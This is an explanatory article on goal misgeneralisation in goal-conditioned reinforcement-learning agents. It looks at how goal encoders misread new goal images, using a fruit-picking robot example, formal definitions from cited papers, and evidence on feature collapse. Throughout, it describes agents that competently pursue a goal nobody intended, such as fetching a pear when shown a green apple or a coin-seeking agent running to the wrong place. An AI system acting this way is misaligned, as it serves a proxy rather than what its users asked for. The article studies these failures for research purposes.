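# Goal misgeneralisation caused by goal encoders that misread new goals

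## Goal-conditioned agents and the encoders that read their goals

A goal-conditioned agent is a learning system, such as the software that controls a robot arm, whose actions depend on its current state and on a goal that a person or another program gives it. One trained agent can therefore pursue many different goals. The goal is often a picture of the desired outcome, which a learned function called the goal encoder turns into a short vector of numbers. The rest of the agent uses this vector to choose its actions. If the encoder gives an unfamiliar goal the wrong vector, an agent that did well in training may competently pursue a goal nobody intended, which is called goal misgeneralisation. The agent may also fail in simpler ways, by wandering about or by carrying on after it has reached the goal.

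Most such agents learn by reinforcement learning. At each step the agent observes the state s of its environment and takes an action a, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a numerical reward. The policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return. The return is the sum of future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ, a little below 1, for every step of delay. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, and the agent does better by taking the shorter route. The value function V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s if it follows its policy.

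A goal-conditioned agent takes a goal g as an extra input, so its policy is π(a|s,g) and its value function is V(s,g). In the simplest version, the reward is 1 when the state matches the goal and 0 otherwise. If the episode ends on arrival, the value function amounts to a measure of distance to the goal. Park, Mann and Levine (2025), in *Dual Goal Representations*, write the best achievable value as γ raised to the power d(s,g), where d is the temporal distance from s to g. In a deterministic environment, this is the number of steps on the shortest path, so a value of 0.86 at γ = 0.99 means the goal is about 15 steps away. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) presents both this interpretation and one for episodes that do not end on arrival, where the value is a scaled probability of finding the agent at the goal at some future time.

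The idea goes back at least to work by Leslie Kaelbling in 1993, according to the survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020). HORDE, a 2011 architecture, still kept a separate value function for every goal. In 2015 Schaul and colleagues replaced the collection with a single neural network that takes the goal as an input, and found that it generalised well to new goals. The change also made a new kind of error possible, because the network returns an answer, good or bad, for any goal, including those for which a system with one function per goal would have no output.

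In *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization*, Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues (2026) distinguish three common definitions of reaching a goal: the agent earns reward whenever it is at the goal, only if it is there at one exact step, or for arriving at any time within a window. They prove that the best policies under the three definitions can differ in the same environment. Their example is an agent that has to cross a river and can either jump, which is quick but usually fails, or walk round by the bridge. So anyone trying to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour needs to know which definition its designers used to train it.

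### From a picture to an action

*Discrete Factorial Representations as an Abstraction for Goal Conditioned RL* (Islam, Zang et al., 2022) describes an agent that picks fruit from a table. A simplified version of this case shows most of what can go wrong. The agent has a camera and a gripper. During training, its user requests either a red apple or a green pear by showing it a picture of the fruit.

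The two goals here can appear in an enormous number of different pictures. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 numbers, and a different lamp, camera angle or tablecloth changes most of them without changing what the user wants, so comparing pictures pixel by pixel doesn't help identify the goal. In *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018) rejected pixel distance as a measure of success because similar arrangements of objects can look extremely different as images. Moving an apple a few centimetres changes more pixels than replacing it with a tomato in the same spot.

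Park and colleagues give this a formal shape. Behind the pictures lies a smaller set of hidden states, for example the true positions of the arm and the objects. Each hidden state can produce many pictures, but each picture comes from exactly one hidden state, and the agent has reached its goal when the hidden state behind the current picture equals the one behind the goal picture. (The "exactly one" is an assumption, and a black-and-white photograph of an apple would break it. No encoder can recover a colour that the picture lacks.)

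The goal encoder, usually written φ, has to make up for the difference in numbers between pictures and goals. The policy becomes π(a|s,φ(g)), and the path from request to movement is:

goal picture g → goal encoder φ → goal representation φ(g) → policy → action

The policy receives only the vector that φ produces from the goal picture, so if φ maps two pictures to the same vector, the policy can't treat them differently. Park and colleagues therefore say a good goal representation must keep enough information for the best possible policy (sufficiency) and drop whatever is irrelevant to reaching the goal (noise invariance). For the fruit agent, the representation should keep the difference between apple and pear and drop the lamp.

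Suppose an agent's goal is given as a picture of an apple on a blue plate. The picture doesn't show whether the plate is part of the goal. Designers who write goals by hand can specify this. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) treats every goal as a yes-or-no test on states, and the designer can make the test ignore any part of the state. For example, a goal might fix an object's horizontal coordinate and leave the vertical one free. When the goal is a picture, the encoder's training determines which of the apple, the plate and the table count, and the result may be wrong.

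The representation may also be used to judge whether the agent has reached the goal, which some part of the system has to do. In *Self-supervised Learning of Distance Functions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2019), for instance, the agent gets its reward, and the episode ends, once the distance between state and goal falls below a threshold. Andrychowicz and colleagues took the distance from the simulator, which has the object's exact position, so no encoder is involved. Nair and colleagues wanted a robot that could learn from camera images alone, without access to true positions, so they used the encoder both to represent the goal for the policy and to compute the reward. Their reward is −‖φ(s) − φ(g)‖, the negative distance between the representations of the current camera image and the goal image. Islam and colleagues do something similar in DGRL, which builds goal representations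 out of discrete codes and rewards the agent by the fraction of codes that state and goal share. In designs like these, an error in φ affects both what the policy aims at and how its success is measured.

### How the encoder and the policy learn

Designers train goal encoders in three main ways, and often mix them.

One way to train the encoder is by reconstruction. A second network, the decoder, redraws the original picture from the encoder's vector, and training reduces the difference between the two pictures. Nair and colleagues used a variational autoencoder, which also pushes the vectors towards a simple bell-shaped distribution so that the system can sample vectors from it as practice goals.

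Contrastive training does without redrawing. The designer feeds in pairs of inputs, some that belong together (two moments from the same stretch of behaviour, say) and some paired at random, and training pulls the vectors of the first sort together and pushes those of the second sort apart. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, pair a state and action with a state that came later in the same run. If ψ encodes the state and action and φ encodes the later state, the score of a pair is the inner product ψ(s,a)·φ(g), and training maximises

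log σ(ψ(s,a)·φ(g⁺)) + log(1 − σ(ψ(s,a)·φ(g⁻))),

where g⁺ is a state that did follow, g⁻ is a random one, and σ squeezes any score into the range from 0 to 1. They prove that the exponential of the best possible score equals the value of taking action a with g as the goal, up to a factor that does not depend on the action. To act, the agent picks the action with the highest score. The encoder in this design is a piece of the value function, and it makes little sense to ask whether "the encoder" or "the value function" got a goal wrong.

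The third way is to train the encoder jointly with the policy, so that the rewards alone shape it. Eysenbach and colleagues report that earlier work often found this unstable, because the policy needs good representations to learn and the representations need a competent policy to improve. Islam and colleagues allow the encoder to be trained before the policy or alongside it. They use plain reconstruction in simple environments and a contrastive method, Deep InfoMax, in harder ones.

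All three fit the encoder to whatever data it gets. Nair and colleagues first trained theirs on images from a robot that moved at random, and they warn that a better policy may later visit states the encoder never trained on, where its vectors can be arbitrary. They therefore kept retraining the encoder on the states the robot reached as it improved. This helps with states the robot reaches by itself, but not with a picture that a user brings in from outside.

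The main difficulty in training the policy is that success is rare. An untrained arm almost never picks up the fruit it was sent for, so it almost never earns a reward to learn from. Andrychowicz and colleagues addressed this with hindsight experience replay, which relabels an episode with a goal the agent actually reached. If the fruit agent sets out for the apple and ends up holding the pear, the training program stores the episode a second time with the pear as its goal, so the agent can learn from it how to pick up a pear. They tested the method on a toy task in which the agent flips one bit at a time to make a row of bits match a target row. A standard algorithm solved the task with up to 13 bits. With relabelling, it solved the task with 50 bits, which has about a million billion possible states.

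Relabelling also makes it harder to tell which goals an agent has trained on. The fruit agent's user only ever asked for two things, but if the gripper once closed on a spoon, the policy may well have trained on "spoon" as a goal. Nair and colleagues draw half of their relabelled goals at random from the space of vectors, so some of their training goals never existed as pictures. A claim that an agent faced a goal it had never trained on has to take relabelled goals into account, not just the user's requests.

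### Four ways a goal can be new

Researchers use "new goal" and "unseen goal" to mean several different things, and an agent that handles one kind of new goal may fail on another.

The mildest kind of new goal is a new picture of a training goal, such as the same red apple under a yellow lamp. The user wants the same thing as in training, and the policy already has the right behaviour. The encoder only has to give this picture a vector close to the ones it gave earlier pictures of the red apple, which is the noise invariance that Park and colleagues ask for.

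Another kind of goal is unseen but comes from the same distribution as the training goals. Suppose the picture also fixes where on a tray the fruit should end up, and training drew the spots at random. A red apple on a spot that never came up is a goal the agent has not practised, though it has practised plenty of similar ones. Andrychowicz and colleagues drew the target positions for their robot tasks at random from a continuous space, so practically every test goal was unseen in the strict sense, but very few were much different from goals the agent had practised. Good performance here shows that the agent can fill in between examples, which is a useful but modest sort of generalisation.

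A green apple is harder because it combines familiar attributes in a new way. The agent has met green things and apples, but in its training every apple was red and every green fruit was a pear. Colour and kind always went together, so the agent could have earned full reward by attending to either one alone, and we can't tell from its training record which it used. A representation with separate parts for colour and kind could express the green apple by combining what it already has for each. Islam and colleagues hope for this when they describe unseen goals as new compositions of codes the system has already learned.

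The last type of new goal includes an attribute or kind of object that did not occur in training. In "a blue plum", for example, both the colour and the fruit are new, so the goal cannot be formed by recombining familiar parts. The encoder will still produce a vector, and the policy will still act on it, but training did nothing to make that vector the right one.

How new a goal is depends on the training data. If some of the training apples had been yellow, colour would have been a little less closely tied to the kind of fruit, and a green apple would be less unfamiliar. It also depends on the part of the agent, because the encoder and the policy can learn from different data. In one maze experiment, Islam and colleagues first trained the encoder on images from random wandering, which covered the small maze well, and then trained the policy to reach only a few positions. The test positions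 were new to the policy, but the encoder had very probably seen them already. If a user shows the fruit agent a blue plum, that goal is new to both its encoder and its policy.

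## When a wrong response to a new goal is goal misgeneralisation

If the fruit agent is shown a picture of a green apple, it might wave its arm about and knock the tray over, or it might pick up the pear and deliver it neatly. Both are failures, but only the neat delivery might be goal misgeneralisation. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) define the term for an agent that trained on a reward R, the intended objective, and then meets a changed environment. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the agent now earns little of R because it "continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a different reward", R′, which they call the behavioural objective. It is a capability failure if the agent earns little of R because it no longer does anything sensible. In their best-known case, a video game agent that trained on levels with a coin at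 the far end runs to the far end even when the coin is elsewhere.

"Appears to optimize" could describe any behaviour, because any behaviour optimises some reward. An agent that walks in circles, for example, maximises a reward for walking in circles. The definition therefore needs a way to distinguish pursuing a goal from merely moving, and *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) had developed one four years earlier.

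### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we can predict a system either from its mechanism or by treating it as if it chose its actions to reach a goal. Which works better depends on the system. Newton's laws directly explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, while "it wants to reach the ground" does not. For the network that picks moves in the Go program AlphaGo, the mechanism is an enormous list of weights, but "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "it heats when the room is cold" and "it keeps the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

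To turn this into a calculation, one lists possible goals and possible devices, a device being a fixed rule that maps observations to actions. Write τ for a trajectory, the record of what the system did. Each goal R makes some trajectories likely and others unlikely, and so does each device d. Averaging over each list, with prior weights η, gives two mixtures:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ|R) η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ|d) η(d)

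If agents and devices are equally probable beforehand, the probability that τ came from an agent is p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ)), by Bayes' rule. Langosco and colleagues formally define goal misgeneralisation as occurring when a policy's reward in the new environment is low and p_agt(τ) exceeds p_dev(τ) on average over its trajectories there. The same calculation ranks the goals by how well each explains the behaviour, which gives an estimate of R′.

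A test of the definition used a grid of 20 by 20 squares, in which each accessible square was a possible goal. The agents mostly took a best step towards their goal, with occasional errors, while the devices chose each step based only on the kind of cell in front of them. A trajectory that went straight to the goal's old location instead of its new one was given a probability of 0.9999 of coming from an agent. A capability failure, in which the trajectory mostly wandered at random, was given a probability of 0.0674, or odds of about 14 to 1 that it came from a device.

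The experimenters constructed these trajectories instead of collecting them from a trained network. For the misgeneralising policy, they used shortest paths to the old goal. For the capability failure, they used up to 50 random steps, unless the path crossed the one route the policy was supposed to have memorised, in which case it followed that route to the end. So the check shows that the formula separates clear cases, but not how well it works on the messier behaviour of real agents. The result also depends on the list of devices. A device that can't observe its own position can't easily reproduce a straight run to one particular square, and a richer list would narrow the gap. Orseau and colleagues accept that the verdict is relative to the observer, and Langosco and colleagues say that a useful prior over objectives is hard to define and that the sums soon become intractable in large environments.

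### Adding a condition on capability

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, do not use the mixtures, partly because they want a definition that also covers systems trained without reinforcement learning. They call a model capable of a task in some setting if it needs little tuning, compared with learning the task from scratch, to do the task well there. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it does the corresponding task well there without any tuning. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if, in the new setting, the model is capable of the intended goal but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one.

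For their own examples, they also require a non-trivial task on which the model does nearly as well as possible. Without this requirement, almost any breakdown would count as goal misgeneralisation. When they turned one agent's view of its world upside down, for example, it got stuck near the top of the map. They count this as a capability failure, even though one could say that the agent was very successfully pursuing the goal of staying there.

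Unlike Langosco and colleagues' definition, Shah and colleagues' requires the model to be capable of the intended goal, so the two classify some failures differently. Suppose the fruit agent sees a picture of a blue plum and fetches the pear, but its gripper is too wide to hold a plum. Under Langosco and colleagues' definition, this is goal misgeneralisation, because the agent competently did something else. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, it is a capability failure, because no quick tuning would have enabled the agent to fetch the plum.

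They admit that "quick tuning" is vague, but it is less vague for a goal-conditioned agent. In a toy example about booking flights, they tune the system by directly changing three numbers that weigh price, stops and night travel, and they count the system as capable of anything that some setting of those numbers would make it do. We can tune the goal representation in the same way. If feeding some vector straight to the policy would make the arm fetch the green apple, the agent is capable of fetching it.

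### Comparing the commanded goal with the pursued goal

The agents in Langosco and colleagues' experiments had a single objective while the environment changed. A goal-conditioned agent gets a new objective with every request, so the commanded goal has to be compared with the pursued goal separately for each request. Listing the goals an agent might have is hard, but here the goals it trained on are an obvious starting point.

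A simple way to write the comparison treats every goal as a task with its own score M, for instance a success rate. Let c₁ be the commanded goal and c₂ some other goal. The agent misgeneralises if there is a c₂ for which

E[M(c₂) | told c₁] > E[M(c₁) | told c₁],

where E stands for the average over many trials. Told to get the green apple, the agent does better at getting the pear.

As it stands, the inequality is far too permissive. Suppose an agent grasps at random and, in 100 trials with the green apple as its goal, picks up the green apple twice and the pear five times. It satisfies the inequality but is bad at picking up either. With twenty objects on the tray, such an agent would very likely pick up some other object more often than the commanded one. Requiring c₂ to score significantly higher than most other goals doesn't help much, because the pear may be the closest object to the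 arm, and over enough trials even a small advantage becomes significant.

The inequality can also be satisfied by an agent that is following its command. Suppose the commanded goal is to put the red apple in a bowl, and in 100 attempts the agent picks up the apple 95 times and gets it into the bowl 80 times. "Pick up the red apple" then has the higher score, but only because it is an easier part of the same task.

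This is why the definition needs the word "capably", and why capability has to be judged by an absolute standard. A sensible standard is the agent's own performance when it is told c₂. Suppose it delivers the pear in 95 trials out of 100 when asked for the pear. If it delivers the pear in 90 trials out of 100 and the green apple in 2 when asked for the green apple, it shows goal misgeneralisation. The groping agent, which delivers the pear in only 5 of those trials, shows a capability failure. An agent that delivers the pear in 45 and acts ineffectually in the rest shows some of each, and reporting the numbers is more informative than arguing about the label.

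*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports two similar checks before it treats a low score as goal misgeneralisation. The first is whether the policy still performs well on levels where the intended goal and the suspected substitute call for the same behaviour. The second is whether the policy scores well on the substitute on levels where the two goals differ. In a game where the agent opens chests with keys, the substitute was hard to write down as a reward, so the experimenters counted the keys the agent was carrying instead. No test level had more than three chests within reach, so an agent carrying more than three keys was probably overvaluing them.

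### Hard cases

**The agent ignores its goal input.** An agent that fetches the red apple whatever picture it sees will have failed every request for a pear in training. This is not goal misgeneralisation, because the agent never performed well. But if the tray in training was blue exactly when the user asked for a pear, the agent could have succeeded by looking only at the tray. An agent that did so would bring a pear when asked for an apple on a blue tray. That is goal misgeneralisation, even if the encoder works perfectly. Dorn, Alex and Krueger, in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, studied a simple environment in which only some goals could be commanded explicitly. They found that agents generally pursued a mixture of goals, which subtle features of the environment may have helped to determine.

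An agent in a grid is told to go to square (5,5) but stops at (5,4). Its trajectory looks purposeful and it gets zero reward, so its behaviour meets the formal definition of goal misgeneralisation. But if (5,4) lies on a shortest path to (5,5), every step it took was also optimal for reaching (5,5), and only the stop counts against it. Varying the starting point helps to identify the goal it is pursuing. If it ends on (5,4) from every direction, even when it has to go past (5,5) to get there, then its goal is (5,4). If it stops one cell short on whichever side it arrives, it may be heading for (5,5) with a success test that triggers too early. If the designers score agents by distance rather than exact arrival, stopping one cell short is only a small failure.

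**The goal is unreachable.** The commanded apple is behind glass, and the arm presses against the glass until time runs out. The arm is trying to do exactly what the user asked, but the formal definition, taken literally, counts this as goal misgeneralisation. That definition requires low reward and goal-directed behaviour, but it doesn't require that the goal which best explains the behaviour differ from the intended one. In the gridworld check, the list of candidate goals included the intended one. The informal definition excludes this case because it requires a different reward R′. Shah and colleagues' definition also excludes it, because no tuning could get the arm through the glass.

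An agent that can reject impossible goals has to judge which ones it can reach, and a mistake in that judgement isn't clearly a failure of either goals or capabilities. For agents that plan using targets, *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates the distinction as whether the target is valid and whether the agent is competent at reaching it. The paper adds that evaluating a target draws on the agent's capabilities, since the agent must know whether and how it could get there. If it wrongly thinks it can, it may also favour a target it should have dropped, so fewer such mistakes would reduce both kinds of failure.

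**The agent fetches the pear when shown a green apple.** If the green apple is on the tray, within reach and no harder to grip than a red one, this is goal misgeneralisation under every definition so far. The agent could be pursuing "fetch the pear" or, if the pear is a little greener than the apple, "fetch the greenest thing". Replacing the green pear with a yellow one would distinguish the two goals. Langosco and colleagues faced the same ambiguity and held that showing that one plausible substitute goal exists is enough to establish misgeneralisation. That seems right for deciding whether the agent has misgeneralised, but not for predicting what it will do next.

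### A wrong goal or a misread instruction?

Suppose we look inside the agent and find that the encoder gave the green apple the pear's vector, and that the policy then responded correctly to that vector. Did the agent have the wrong goal, or did it make a perceptual error?

The definitions support calling a goal encoder's misreading a wrong goal. Shah and colleagues say that theirs doesn't require the model to have an internal representation of a goal, or a desire to pursue one. They also apply the term "goal misgeneralisation" to image classifiers. One classifier, built to spot malignant skin lesions, was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the photograph, and they suggest that its goal can be described as detecting rulers. A classifier only perceives, so if its errors can count, it is hard to see why a goal encoder's can't. Langosco and colleagues also introduce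 their coin example as an agent that "might not recognize the coin when it is positioned elsewhere", which sounds a lot like a perceptual error.

The distinction matters in practice because an agent that breaks down can cause accidents, but an agent that competently pursues the wrong thing can use what it has learned to bring about a bad outcome. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had learned to follow a partner round a set of coloured spheres. When they gave it a partner that took the spheres in the wrong order, it kept following and scored far worse than an agent moving at random. Someone who has to decide how dangerous a robot is will care about this difference whichever part of the network is responsible. In some designs, such as the contrastive method of Eysenbach and colleagues, there isn't a clear boundary between the parts.

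On the opposing view, the fruit agent is like a waiter who mishears an order and brings pear tart instead of apple tart. Nobody concludes that the waiter has stopped wanting to bring people what they ordered. Likewise, the agent's policy fetches whatever the vector stands for, which is what its designers trained it to do. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) defines goal misgeneralisation as an AI learning a goal that seems correct in training but proves wrong in deployment. To apply that definition to the fruit agent, one would have to say which wrong goal it learned.

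In the green apple case, the agent's goal is "fetch the fruit of the colour shown", which earned full reward in training and differed from the user's intention only later. *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, a post that accompanied Shah and colleagues' paper, describes the core feature of goal misgeneralisation as a goal that was correlated with the intended one in training but differs from it in some test situations. But suppose the encoder gives the blue plum the red apple's vector, for no reason that anyone can find in the training data. The only standing goal that fits the agent's whole record is then something like "do as you are told, except bring a red apple when shown a blue plum". Calling that a goal stretches the word, though the agent looks purposeful in each episode. I think this is the best argument for treating the error as perceptual. It applies to accidental encoder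 errors, not to those that follow a pattern in the training data.

A weaker argument is that researchers already treat corrupted perception as a capability failure. Shah and colleagues' upside-down agent is one example, and conference slides by Langosco and colleagues illustrate capability failure with an agent whose images have the wrong contrast. But the upside-down agent counted as a capability failure because it stopped behaving coherently. If it had competently gone to the wrong sphere, the same definition would have classed its behaviour as goal misgeneralisation.

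The case for separating the two by cause is stronger when the aim is to repair the agent. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes an agent that plans using a learned model of how the world changes and another of how much reward each state brings. Improving the world model would probably reduce capability failures. But if the reward model is biased, the same improvement could make goal misgeneralisation worse, because the agent would plan more competently towards the wrong thing. Similarly, more practice at gripping would only make the fruit agent deliver the pear more reliably. A better encoder would not help an agent that relies on the colour of the tray.

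*Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects to the term on related grounds. It contrasts an AI that pursues a faulty concept of happiness with one that never pursued happiness but whose other goals happened to produce it during training. The essay argues that the two need quite different solutions, and that lumping them together encourages people to dismiss both as a lack of skill that smarter systems will outgrow. A smarter system may understand what humans mean and still not pursue it. Some replies defend the term as a neutral description of behaviour, meaning that the agent learned in some situations, acted in others, and did something its programmers did not intend. Another reply says the two cases are not very different, because in both the AI ended up with the wrong goal.

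The objection that these failures show a lack of skill is partly fair for goal encoders. An encoder that confuses apples with pears does lack a skill, and better training may supply it. That is a reason to record the cause next to the label "goal misgeneralisation", but it doesn't show that the label is wrong. Langosco and colleagues say that an agent's capabilities roughly correspond to its grasp of how the environment works, and its goals to its grasp of the reward. In a goal-conditioned agent the reward depends on the commanded goal, so misreading the goal picture is an error about the reward, while misreading the current camera image is an error about the situation. An agent that uses one encoder for both pictures, as Nair and colleagues' robot does, can make both errors because of a single fault. If it mistakes green apples for pears in both the goal picture and the camera image, it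 might correctly deliver an apple by accident.

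## How an encoder gives a new goal the wrong representation

Islam and colleagues briefly explain that new goals are hard because the goal encoder "may fail to generalize". The full argument has four steps.

1. The policy sees the goal only through its representation, φ(g).
2. Training constrains φ, and the policy's response to its vectors, only on the training goals and near them.
3. The vector of a new goal may therefore coincide with the vector of a training goal, or fall outside the region in which the policy trained.
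4. If it coincides, the agent competently pursues the old goal. If it falls outside, training does not settle what the agent does.

This shows that misreadings can happen, not that they are common, and every step has exceptions.

### Two goals with the same vector

Suppose the encoder gives the green apple (g′) exactly the vector it gives the green pear (g), so that φ(g′) = φ(g). Then, for every state s and action a,

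π(a|s,φ(g′)) = π(a|s,φ(g)),

because both sides are the same function applied to the same inputs. If the agent starts from the same state, it has the same chance of taking each first action, then of reaching each next state, and so on to the end of the episode. If it delivers the pear in 95 trials out of 100 when asked for the pear, it also does so in 95 out of 100 when asked for the green apple.

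Fixing this requires changing the encoder or giving the policy another source of information about the goal. A larger policy network, more practice at gripping or a longer memory of the episode would not help, because the policy would still receive the same vector for both requests. If the gripper can deliver only one fruit per episode, the success rates for the two requests add up to at most 100%. Retraining the policy on the green apple could move them from 95% and 5% to 50% and 50%, but no policy could do well on both.

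A near-collision is less final. Suppose the two vectors differ slightly, and in every state the difference shifts at most 0.001 of the probability from some actions to others. Over 50 steps, the chance of any outcome can then change by at most 50 × 0.001, or 5 percentage points, so the agent still delivers the pear in at least 90 trials out of 100. But the two goals do have different vectors, and more training could make the policy sensitive to the difference. (Snapping vectors to the nearest learned code, as DGRL does, can turn a near-collision into an exact one.)

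Not every collision is a fault, since different pictures of one goal ought to share a vector.

The result depends on the vector being the policy's only source of information about the goal, as it is in most designs. According to *DAGR* (2026), the outputs of the goal encoder and the state encoder are usually combined only inside the policy and value networks, so a goal has the same vector whatever the agent's situation. The paper proposes a vector φ(g|s) that also depends on the current state, which could make the difference between an apple and a pear clearer when both are on the tray. But the method refines an existing φ(g), and if its only inputs are φ(g) and the state, it can't separate two goals that already have the same φ(g).

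A policy that depends entirely on φ(g) may still not need a very good φ(g). In *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) distorted the geometry of goal vectors in mazes and found almost no change in performance. Distorting vectors is a milder fault than merging them, though, because a policy can learn to use distorted vectors as long as they remain distinct.

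### An example in two dimensions

A made-up encoder represents each goal as a vector of two numbers. Training has put the red apple at (1, 0) and the green pear at (0, 1). The encoder relies almost entirely on colour, so it puts the green apple at (0.1, 0.9), which is √(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.14 from the pear and √(0.9² + 0.9²) ≈ 1.27 from the red apple. It puts the blue plum at (3, 2.5), which is 3.20 from the red apple and 3.35 from the pear, although those two are only 1.41 apart.

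How the agent uses these vectors depends on its policy. Suppose the red apple and the pear are both 30 cm in front of the arm, with the apple 20 cm to the left of the arm's centre line and the pear 20 cm to the right. All three of the following policies would earn full reward in training.

| Policy | Red apple (1, 0) | Green pear (0, 1) | Green apple (0.1, 0.9) | Blue plum (3, 2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
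| Fetch the red apple if the first number is larger, otherwise the pear | red apple | pear | pear | red apple |
| Fetch the pear if the second number is above 0.5, otherwise the red apple | red apple | pear | pear | pear |
| Reach for (first number × apple's position) + (second number × pear's position) | red apple | pear | a point 4 cm from the pear | a point 1.65 m away |

When the goal is the green apple, the policies behave almost the same way, since a wide gripper that closes 4 cm from the pear's centre will probably still pick up the pear. When the goal is the plum, they behave completely differently, and the training rewards don't favour any one of them. Two competently fetch a fruit nobody asked for, while the third reaches towards empty air. So a vector outside the trained region can lead to either goal misgeneralisation or a capability failure.

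An encoder that relied on the kind of fruit instead of its colour might have put the green apple at (0.9, 0.1). The agent would then have gone for the red apple, which is closer to the request but still wrong. An encoder that weighed colour and kind equally would have put it at (0.5, 0.5), and the third policy would have closed the gripper on the empty space between the two fruits. No point on the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1) represents "green apple", because colour and kind change together along it. The encoder would need separate directions for colour and kind.

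### How far the effects of training reach

The encoder often learns from a wider set of pictures than the policy does, as it did in Islam and colleagues' maze, so in many systems training constrains it on more than the training goals and those near them. *Imagine Beyond!* (2025) observes that many designers build agents on pre-trained representations but usually don't address how to collect the data for them. If those data included plums, the encoder might give the blue plum a sensible vector, and the only problem would be that the policy had never been trained on it.

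The argument also fails when a new goal lies between training goals and the right behaviour lies between the behaviours learned for them. Suppose the user wants the fruit placed 37 cm along the tray, and the agent has practised with 36 and 38 cm. A smooth encoder gives the new goal a vector between those for the two practised goals, a smooth policy produces a movement between the two practised movements, and the fruit ends up in about the right place. Interpolating between an apple and a pear doesn't work, because no useful behaviour lies halfway between fetching one and fetching the other.

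A network's structure can constrain its behaviour even on goals far from those it was trained on. *Equivariant Goal Conditioned Contrastive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests an agent with a built-in rotational symmetry, which means that if the scene and the goal rotate together, the agent's actions rotate with them. The experimenters placed all the training goals in one quadrant of the workspace and then tested the agent over the whole of it. The agent did better than an ordinary contrastive one, though both did worse than agents trained on goals from the whole workspace. Designers must know about a symmetry to build it in, and rotational symmetry doesn't help when a new goal differs from the training goals in colour or kind of object.

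Park and colleagues also report better generalisation with a representation that describes a goal by its temporal distance from every state. If the distances are exact, two different goals can't have the same representation. If goals g and g′ were equally far from every state, the distance from g to g′ would equal the distance from g to itself, which is 0, so they would be the same state. In practice, a network estimates the distances, and its estimates for an unfamiliar picture can be wrong.

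Most of the evidence that networks give new inputs the same representations as old ones comes from image classifiers, where researchers call this feature collapse. In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) trained a network to separate two clusters of points in a plane. The network mapped the plane onto a line and placed a point from well outside both clusters on top of one of them.

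They also tested whether classifiers trained on photographs of animals and vehicles could recognise pictures of house numbers as unfamiliar. One method scored 0.498, where 0.5 is guessing, even though it classified 93.6% of familiar pictures correctly. With a constraint that made the network roughly preserve distances between inputs, it scored 0.959. The two versions used different network architectures, so the constraint may not explain the whole difference. The training objective also directly encouraged collapse, which a goal encoder's objective need not do. A second method scored 0.876 without the constraint, so the problem varies in severity. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) reports a test in which regularising the features removed all overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Unconstrained networks therefore tend to produce collisions, but designers can reduce this tendency.

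Neural networks can respond fairly predictably to inputs unlike anything in training. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) studied networks trained on eight datasets of images and text. The further an input was from the training data, the closer the output came to a constant, roughly the best answer the network could have given without seeing the input. They trace this to the network's internal features, which shrink for unfamiliar inputs, so the parts of the network that don't depend on the input dominate the output. They also found exceptions, such as images altered to mislead the network.

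If goal encoders behave the same way, new goals may more often get vectors near some default value than vectors like (3, 2.5), and a blue plum and a purple aubergine might both get nearly the same vector. The policy might also fall back on what it would do without seeing the goal. Suppose it learned by imitation, and 70% of the demonstrations showed the arm fetching the apple. It would usually start towards the apple and, once close, carry on, because in the demonstrations an arm in that position was nearly always fetching the apple. That would look like competent pursuit of a training goal, even if the encoder gave the plum and the apple clearly different vectors. However, Kang and colleagues tested only supervised learning, so this is a guess about goal-conditioned agents.

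### Errors in the policy instead of the encoder

An agent can also fetch the wrong fruit when the encoder represents the goal correctly. Suppose the encoder outputs two numbers, the first for kind (0 for apple, 1 for pear) and the second for colour (0 for red, 1 for green). The red apple is at (0, 0), the green pear at (1, 1) and the green apple at (0, 1), at a distance of 1 from both. The vector (0, 1) contains all the information the policy needs, but the policy was trained only on (0, 0) and (1, 1). A policy that used only the second number would have earned full reward in training, but it would fetch the pear when given (0, 1).

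This agent behaves just like the one with the colour-reliant encoder, but different fixes would work. Practice with the green apple would teach this agent's policy to use the first number, without any change to the encoder. The same practice would be useless if the green apple and the pear had exactly the same vector. Feeding the policy a corrected vector can help only if the encoder was at fault.

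The blue plum doesn't clearly belong to either category. No other goal in the example is at (3, 2.5), so the encoder still distinguishes the plum from the other fruits, and a policy trained on this vector could fetch the plum. One could attribute the failure to the encoder, because it produces a vector the policy can't use, or to the policy, because it hasn't learned to use that vector. A vector has no meaning apart from how the policy responds to it, so only a collision is clearly the encoder's fault.

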